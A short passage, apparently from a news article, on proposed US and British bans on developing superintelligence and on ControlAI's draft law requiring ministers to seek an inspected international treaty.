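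Miotti adds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. But a Chinese government that didn't believe this might see an American ban as an opportunity. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the issue but did not endorse their ban, saying a more measured approach was necessary.

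National bans could still help before a treaty exists. A US ban would directly restrain many of the leading developers and could show other governments that the United States was willing to accept limits itself. A British ban would restrain fewer companies. ControlAI's draft does not cover work done entirely abroad, so developers could avoid it by moving their work to another country. The draft therefore requires ministers to seek a worldwide agreement with inspections and measures to induce other states to join.
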